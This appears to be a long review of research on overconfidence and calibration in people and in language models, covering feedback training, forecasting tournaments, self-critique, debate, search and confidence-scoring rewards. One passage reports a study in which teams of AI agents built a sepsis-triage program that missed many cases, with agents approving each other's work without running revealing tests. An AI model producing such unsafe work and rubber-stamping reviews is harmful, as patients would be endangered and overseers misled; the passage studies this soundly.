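Just asking people to rate their confidence can change how they make decisions. In *Confidence ratings increase response thresholds in decision making* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023), 28 people judged whether orange or blue covered more of a rectangle. In some blocks, they rated their confidence after each decision. In others, they pressed a number chosen by the computer, so that both conditions required an extra key press. They received no feedback on their answers during the task.

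When people had to rate their confidence, they took longer to decide (1.74 seconds against 1.52) and were right more often (82% against 79%). A model of their response times indicated that they waited for more evidence before choosing. Earlier studies also found that confidence ratings slow people down, but some found no gain in accuracy.

Being cautious in this sense is different from being less confident. Li and colleagues can't tell whether asking for ratings reduced overconfidence, because they have no record of how confident people were when nobody asked. The coloured rectangle also stayed on the screen until people answered, so waiting gave them a longer look at the evidence. Rating their confidence may help people less when they are recalling an event from years ago, because they have no picture to look at.

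### Assigned and real dissenters

A group can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the majority. *Known Unknowns* lists this among the techniques that tend to improve calibration. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001), however, compared groups in which one member really disagreed with groups in which someone had been assigned to disagree. Real dissent led people to think of more original ideas, while a devil's advocate tended to make them think of more support for their initial view.

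People may find it easier to dismiss an objection when they know the speaker doesn't believe it. They may also feel that they have heard the other side and can safely ignore it. Role-played criticism would then be rather like a person's own list of objections, which can make them feel they have doubted their view enough without threatening it. However, Nemeth's experiments measured the ideas people came up with, not whether their confidence matched their accuracy.

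A critic's sincerity probably matters less when the group can check the argument on the spot. Trouche and colleagues' participants accepted good arguments on logic problems without knowing how confident the arguer was. A group forecasting next year's sales has less evidence to judge an argument by, so whether the critic believes what she says counts as evidence too.

### Training with scored feedback

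Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people answer 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions and showed them after each session how their confidence compared with their accuracy. Among the 12 people who trained on questions about as hard as those in Koriat and colleagues' experiment, overconfidence fell from 6.3 points to 2.0, a reduction of about two thirds. This is almost the same proportion as in the first experiment on writing reasons. A remedy people can use alone, such as writing reasons, can therefore work as well as feedback under good conditions, though its benefits have been less reliable.

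Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. Koriat and colleagues took this to mean that people had learned a simple adjustment, such as saying 70% when they would have said 80%. The improvement did not carry over to questions with different content, even when people answered in the same format.

Training can still have some benefit a year later. Perceptronics reports a comparison of 15 people trained a year earlier, 12 untrained people, and eight academics who studied confidence for a living. All answered 500 questions. The trained people did somewhat better than the untrained people, who were overconfident on all but the easiest questions. The academics knew that people tend to be overconfident and had corrected for it so strongly that they were underconfident, but their confidence changed far too little between easy and hard questions. Knowing about the bias had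 helped them lower their confidence but had not made them much better at recognizing which answers were likely to be wrong.

In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), Kelly and Mandel found the same problem in a commercial course. Seventy Canadian intelligence analysts took the three-to-four-hour online course, which included repeated tests and feedback. It taught them to do a premortem on each answer and to compare two imaginary bets, one that pays $1,000 if the answer is right and one that pays $1,000 with a probability equal to their stated confidence. An analyst who says 90% but prefers the second bet should lower her stated confidence.

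Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions about city populations and gave 20 ranges that they thought were each 90% likely to contain a city's population. At first, they were overconfident in their ranges and underconfident in their true-or-false answers. After the course, they were better calibrated on the ranges but even more underconfident on the true-or-false questions. Averaged over both tasks, overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1, but this overstates the improvement because underconfidence on one task offsets overconfidence on the other. The published averages imply that the analysts were still overconfident by at least about 14 points on the ranges.

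Analysts who improved more on one task didn't tend to improve more on the other, which suggests that the course lowered their confidence rather than teaching them a general skill. The study had no control group, so practice may explain some of the change, but practice alone wouldn't obviously lower confidence in both tasks. The course also covered overconfidence much more than underconfidence. Training that warned equally about both might work better.

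The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) proposes calibration as the standard test of whether a debiasing method works. Calibration is a sensible target, but the result can depend on which tasks a trial uses. Kelly and Mandel would have judged the course highly effective if they had asked only for ranges, and harmful if they had asked only true-or-false questions. A trial therefore needs tasks on which people start out underconfident as well as tasks on which they start out overconfident.

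*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) combined 54 randomized trials with 10,941 participants. *Change my mind* (2025), a University of Queensland news article about the work of the university's researchers, reports that training can reverse erroneous thinking. This evidence on debiasing in general doesn't settle whether training reduces overconfidence, because training that helps people avoid some other error might do little for it.

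### Learning the answer in hindsight

Feedback may also teach people less if they see the right answer before committing to one, because they can then tell themselves that they would have got it right. Researchers have long suspected that this makes people more confident in later decisions, but Silverstein (2025), in *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, found no earlier experiment that had shown it.

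Silverstein had 842 people practise choosing the larger of two mathematical expressions. One group, the hindsight group, saw the right answer marked and indicated whether they would have chosen it. The others answered with or without feedback. Before the test, the hindsight group was more confident than the group without feedback, but no more confident than the group with feedback. This seems to be because people without feedback lost confidence during practice, while the hindsight group's confidence didn't rise. A second study, with 199 students, replicated the key findings.

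So hindsight may keep confidence higher than unscored practice would, but this is not good evidence that it raises confidence. The fall in confidence in the group without feedback also goes against the simplest version of the hypothesis, although answering a series of new problems isn't the same as thinking for a long time about one.

### Forecasting tournaments

The largest trial of training and teamwork took place in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made over three years. The 344 questions included whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by a certain date. The organizers randomly assigned the volunteers to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive an hour of training or none.

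The training encouraged forecasters to look up how often similar events had happened, to average several opinions (including their own), and to use statistical models where possible. It also warned them about overconfidence and excessive caution, and included a short test with feedback. Team members explained their forecasts and criticized one another's, but each could submit their own probability.

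| Condition | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Among people working alone, an hour of training roughly halved overconfidence, mostly by lowering confidence. Teamwork mainly raised accuracy, and its effect on overconfidence was not statistically significant without training. The effects were small in absolute terms because even the untrained forecasters were fairly well calibrated. But the benefit of training lasted for the rest of the year and applied to new questions on many subjects, which is better evidence of transfer than the earlier laboratory studies provide. Mellers and colleagues (2014) also found that training, teamwork and tracking (putting the best forecasters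 together in teams) improved forecasts in the first two years.

The teams differed in several ways from the groups whose opinions merely hardened. Their members could read the news, received advice on how to criticize one another, and never had to agree. They also knew that every forecast would eventually be scored against what happened. The tournament can't show which of these differences mattered most. It also can't show what would have happened without feedback, because every forecaster received regular scores.

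The scores alone don't seem to have been enough. Forecasters with two or three years of experience were about as well calibrated as those with one. Forecasts made with complete certainty came true only 84% of the time, while those made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time. The most certain forecasts were especially unreliable when people made them soon after a question opened, before most of the relevant events had happened.

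## Trials of self-critique and outside checks in language models

Asking a language model to review its own answer often doesn't make the answer more accurate, and in some tests has made it worse. Checks that use outside tools, such as a search engine or a proof checker, have worked better. Training that scores a model's stated confidence against the right answers has reduced overconfidence most clearly, though models trained this way are still overconfident on unfamiliar questions.

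### Asking a model to review its answer

By 2023, several papers had reported that language models could improve their reasoning by criticizing it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced some of these gains to a flaw in the experiments. The experimenters had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop reviewing, so the model could not change a correct answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with and without this help. A model answered a question, looked for problems with its answer, and answered again, for up to two rounds of review.

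| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews | Reviews stop once the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Knowing when to stop can raise accuracy a lot by itself. The common-sense questions have five options, so someone who started with GPT-3.5's answers and replaced the wrong ones by guessing at random among the remaining options, up to twice per question, would reach about 88%. GPT-3.5's 89.7% is hardly better. GPT-4's 85.5% is worse than the 91% it could have reached by guessing, presumably because it often kept its first answer.

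Huang and colleagues suggest that the request for a review caused some of the errors by pushing GPT-3.5 towards another option, since the wrong options often looked relevant too. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo only to verify its answer and explain, its accuracy after two rounds was 91.0% in mathematics and 83.5% on common sense, each half a point lower than before. They tested the GPT-4 models on only 200 questions of each kind, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

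These models are now old, and newer reasoning models review their work without being asked. Cheng and colleagues found that most of this checking leaves the answer unchanged. An explicit request for self-criticism may still improve calibration slightly. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a small reasoning model analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Its expected calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.34 on the kind of question it had trained on and from 0.46 to 0.39 on other kinds, but the model was still badly miscalibrated, and its accuracy fell by about a point.

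### When a critic helps

A review can correct wrong answers or spoil right ones, and an accurate model has far more right answers than wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and a review corrects half of its mistakes but spoils one in twenty of its right answers. The corrections add 2.5 percentage points and the spoiled answers subtract 4.75, so accuracy falls to about 93%. The same review would help a model that is right only 60% of the time, because that model has many more mistakes to correct.

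A critic can avoid turning right answers into wrong ones if checking an answer is easier than producing it. A model can easily confirm that 14 and 48 add up to 62, even if it would struggle to find every subset of a list with that sum. But to check a botanist's birthday from memory, it has to recall the same fact it needed to answer the question.

The critic's errors also need to differ from the author's. Suppose an author is right 60% of the time, and a critic rejects 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. An answer that the critic accepts is then right 82% of the time, so its approval is a good reason to be more confident. If the critic shares the author's mistakes and rejects only 10% of the wrong answers, the figure stays at 60%. An author who feels 82% sure after this second review is overconfident by 22 points.

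Two copies of one model can make different mistakes if they work separately, but they may lose this advantage once they read each other's answers. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate school mathematics problems. After two rounds, which took nine responses in all, the copies were right 83.0% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. A majority vote among nine separate answers, which used the same amount of computation as the debate, was right 88.2% of the time.

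### Debates that both sides expect to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) measured confidence instead of accuracy. They had ten models argue for or against six policy motions in 60 debates, each with an opening, a rebuttal and a closing round. After each of its speeches, a model privately stated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100. In the later rounds, it had read its opponent's speeches from earlier rounds but not from the current one.

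This design can reveal overconfidence without anyone judging the debates. Each debate has one winner and one loser, so exactly half of all debaters win. Average confidence above 50% across both sides is therefore overconfidence.

| Debate | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Identical models | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Identical models, told they had a 50% chance | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

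When different models debated each other, overconfidence grew from 23 points to 33. A rational debater's confidence in the claim "I will win this debate" should not rise on average, because the claim is fixed and the martingale property applies. Both sides tended to become surer even though each had an opponent criticizing its arguments throughout.

By the end of 62% of the debates between different models, both sides were more than 75% sure of winning. Well-calibrated debaters couldn't do this so often, because only half of their predictions in those debates could come true. Prasad and Nguyen call such a result logically impossible, but it isn't strictly impossible, since two debaters with different information can each have good reason to expect a win.

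The cause of the rise in confidence is less clear. Nobody ran a version in which models wrote three speeches without an opponent, so the increase could have come from reading the other side's arguments or just from writing more of their own. People in Heath and Gonzalez's preliminary test became more confident after building a case alone, which makes the second explanation plausible. The models were also told to think of their confidence as a bet in dollars. A gambler offered even odds might stake a lot on a 60% chance, so the figures they gave may not be pure estimates of probability. The AI judges often disagreed about who had won, so the study can't show whether the more confident side won more often.

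Prasad and Nguyen also tried having models consider the opposite, by telling them to think about both why they would win and how their opponent could win. Confidence then rose by only 3 points, from 67% to 70%, but the models still ended 20 points overconfident. In another version, the researchers told models that their opponent was highly skilled, although it was an identical copy. The models should have expected to lose more often than not, but their confidence started at 64% and rose by 7 points.

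### Reviewers and a safety lead

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied mutual criticism in practical work. In one task, a project manager and eight programmers, all copies of one Claude model, built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't meet both targets, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

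With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases that the team's program caught was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a program that one agent had built alone. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close this gap. It made little difference whether the reviewer was a partner, a fellow programmer or the manager, or whether the instructions told reviewers to test the safety of the whole system.

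Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked for three of the five models but had inconsistent results for the other two. The most reliable remedy was to combine a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

The safety lead was another copy of the same model, so its success did not come from having different blind spots. Agents in ordinary teams tested the complete program less often and were less likely to fix the problems they found. When Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether agents had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the single agent's average advantage across the models shrank from 24 points to 4. This explanation fitted less well in a second task, building a news recommender.

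The study measured how teams traded safety against cost, and a program that misses cases to save money isn't necessarily overconfident. But the results suggest a practical weakness in mutual review, which is that several agents can approve work without any of them running the test that would reveal its flaws.

### Searching for evidence

A search engine can supply facts that neither an author nor its critic knows. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini questions that require hard-to-find information, with and without a search tool, and varied how much it reasoned. With search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the share of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, the model wrote nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens at the highest setting as at the lowest, but its accuracy didn't change and its share of wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points.

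With search, the model answered slightly more of the questions at the highest setting (61% against 58%), and the share of its answers that were right rose from 71% to 87%. It therefore became more reliable without declining more questions. Without search, the additional answers were wrong, as one would expect when questions depend on information the model lacks.

Zhao and colleagues describe the questions as compute-limited when the model can search. But a model that reasons for longer may also search more, so the improvement with longer reasoning could come from finding more evidence or from reasoning more about what it had already found. Giving the model a fixed set of documents and varying only how long it reasons would separate the two effects.

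Search produced an even larger gain in the study by Lacombe and colleagues, in which models predicted the confidence labels that climate scientists had assigned to statements. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the right label for 48.7% of statements without search and 89.3% with it. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was lack of access to evidence.

However, the model may have looked up the labels. The researchers had copied the statements from published reports, which print the confidence level in brackets at the end of each sentence, so a search for a statement could return the original with its label. Lacombe and colleagues discuss whether models had seen the reports during training, but not whether the search tool found those reports.

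The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did almost as well with search (88.3%), as one would expect if the task had become copying. A model that Lacombe and colleagues had trained on thousands of labelled statements reached only 53.7% without search, so the labels are hard to infer from the wording alone. But search could also have helped both Gemini models by finding good evidence about the climate. Blocking the reports and any copies of them would show how much of the gain remains when a model has to judge the evidence itself.

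Finding the label is right for someone who wants to know what the scientists concluded, but it doesn't show that search makes a model better at judging how strong the evidence is.

### Proof checkers

Mathematics allows a much stricter check. In a language such as Lean, a person or model writes every step of a proof in a form a computer can verify, and the checker rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the rules. This almost eliminates the danger of a slip in a long argument, which troubled Hume.

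In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a machine-checked Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm with no human input.

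A strict check matters most when a model makes many attempts. Suppose it writes 1,000 proofs of a difficult claim and only one is sound. A critic that accepts the sound proof but lets through 5% of the flawed ones will approve about 51 proofs, so an approved proof has only about a 2% chance of being sound. More attempts would give the critic more chances to make a mistake. A proof checker avoids this problem even when the model searches for a very long time, because it rejects the flawed attempts.

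The checker verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to make sure that the statement means what was intended. For example, a careless definition of an algorithm might allow a different program for each number of variables, with no limit on the program's size. A program could then contain a table of every 3-SAT problem with that many variables and its answer. Looking up an answer would be quick, so a valid proof could "refute" the hypothesis without providing a usable method. Mathematicians guard against this by reading the definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof, and by finding other proofs that they can follow.

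If a model fails to prove a claim, a checker can't establish how confident the model should be in it, because the claim may be false or just hard to prove. Most questions outside mathematics and programming have no such checker.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can also provide feedback during training, so that a model gives better estimates later when nobody checks them. The usual training for reasoning models gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore scores the same as a well-supported answer, and claiming certainty carries no penalty.

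Damani and colleagues had a model state its confidence after each answer and subtracted a penalty based on the Brier score:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $q$ is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%.

To see why this rewards honesty, suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The average reward is then

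$$p - \big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

A model's average reward for an answer is highest when it states its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, the average reward is 0.36 when the model says 60%, but only 0.24 when it says 95%. A model that states its true chance, $p$, gets an average reward of $p^2$, so it also gets more by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

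Some scoring rules that reward honest probabilities would fail here. Under a logarithmic score, a model that honestly reports a 30% chance of being right would earn −0.31 on average. It could earn zero by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. An honest attempt would score above zero on average only if the model had more than about a 65% chance of being right. The Brier penalty avoids this problem because an honest attempt with probability $p$ of being right earns $p^2$ on average, which is never below zero.

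Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions using several paragraphs of text that sometimes lacked the information needed. They compared training with their reward to training with the usual one.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | ECE on other kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

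With the usual reward, the model's accuracy and calibration error added up to 100%, which suggests that it claimed to be almost certain of every answer. Training with this reward also made calibration worse on other kinds of questions. Scoring the model's confidence nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and halved it on the others, with little effect on accuracy.

The model trained this way also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. When Damani and colleagues removed the analysis, the model's ECE rose to 0.09 on familiar questions and 0.26 on the others. Both figures were still much better than those of the model that wrote an analysis but was trained only on correctness. Most of the improvement therefore came from the scoring, though the analysis also helped.

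### Confidence before and after thinking

*CALIBER* has a model state its confidence before and after thinking, and scores the two estimates differently. Before thinking, the model can only estimate how often it solves a problem like this one. After thinking, it can also judge the particular answer it has reached. If it solves a problem in six of eight attempts, its first estimate should be 75% every time. Training scores the second estimate against 100% on the six successful attempts and 0% on the two failures.

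On mathematics problems, this training reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's ECE from 0.208 to 0.028, measured after thinking, while the best single-estimate method reached 0.059. Accuracy with the two-estimate training was 78.0%, about a point lower than with training on correctness alone. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the two-estimate method and a rival had almost the same ECE, at 0.022 and 0.023, but their AUROCs were 0.797 and 0.508. The rival's confidence was therefore barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

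The two estimates also show how thinking changed the model's confidence. On three kinds of question it hadn't trained on, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong. It received no feedback on these questions, so its own reasoning helped it tell right answers from wrong ones. The difference is modest, but if deliberation made models surer of whatever they had concluded, confidence would have risen on the wrong answers too.

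The training didn't remove overconfidence on obscure facts. On SimpleQA, the smaller model was right only 5% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.296. If all of that error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 35%. The same model trained only on correctness did much worse, with an ECE of 0.789.

The researchers tested whether each estimate needed its own target by swapping the two targets. On unfamiliar questions, the original targets gave both models a lower ECE on all three sets. On mathematics, they gave the larger model a much lower ECE (0.022 against 0.087) but the smaller one a slightly higher ECE (0.028 against 0.024). Matching the target to what the model knows at each point seems to matter mostly when the questions are unfamiliar.

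### Confidence levels a model rarely tries

In September 2026, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* described an obstacle to this kind of training. Before training, three reasoning models put nearly all their confidence ratings at a few high values, with fewer than 5% below 50%. Their ratings were mostly high even when their answers were wrong.

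During training, a model learns from the reward that each confidence rating earns, so it learns little about ratings it rarely gives. Suppose it gives a rating of 95% on 99 out of 100 attempts at a kind of question it usually gets wrong. A rating of 20% would earn more reward, but the model almost never tries it and so has little chance to learn this. The researchers prove that the training signal shrinks as one rating becomes more dominant.

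They found that Qwen3-8B still used only a few confidence values after training with Damani and colleagues' reward. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. It had learned to lower its confidence, but not nearly enough on the harder problems.

The researchers also report that AUROC did not rise during training, and conclude that the model had not learned to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But in their final tests, average AUROC across eight sets of mathematics problems was 0.72 for the original model and 0.82 after training with the confidence reward. The reward seems to improve discrimination, even if the concentration of ratings limits how much.

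To fix this, they show the model a wide range of confidence levels before the reward-based training begins. They collect 50 of its answers to each question and assign each answer a confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the answer is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, its right answers get 80% and its wrong ones 30%, which average 60% across all 50 answers. They then train the model on equal numbers of examples at each confidence level. It learns to state low confidence in its wrong answers, but not to imitate the reasoning that produced them.

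This preparation lowered the average ECE under the same confidence reward from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions. Average AUROC and accuracy also rose slightly on both. The preparation improved average calibration with four other training methods too, but with all five methods the error was still at least 0.17 on the general questions, which were unlike the training questions.
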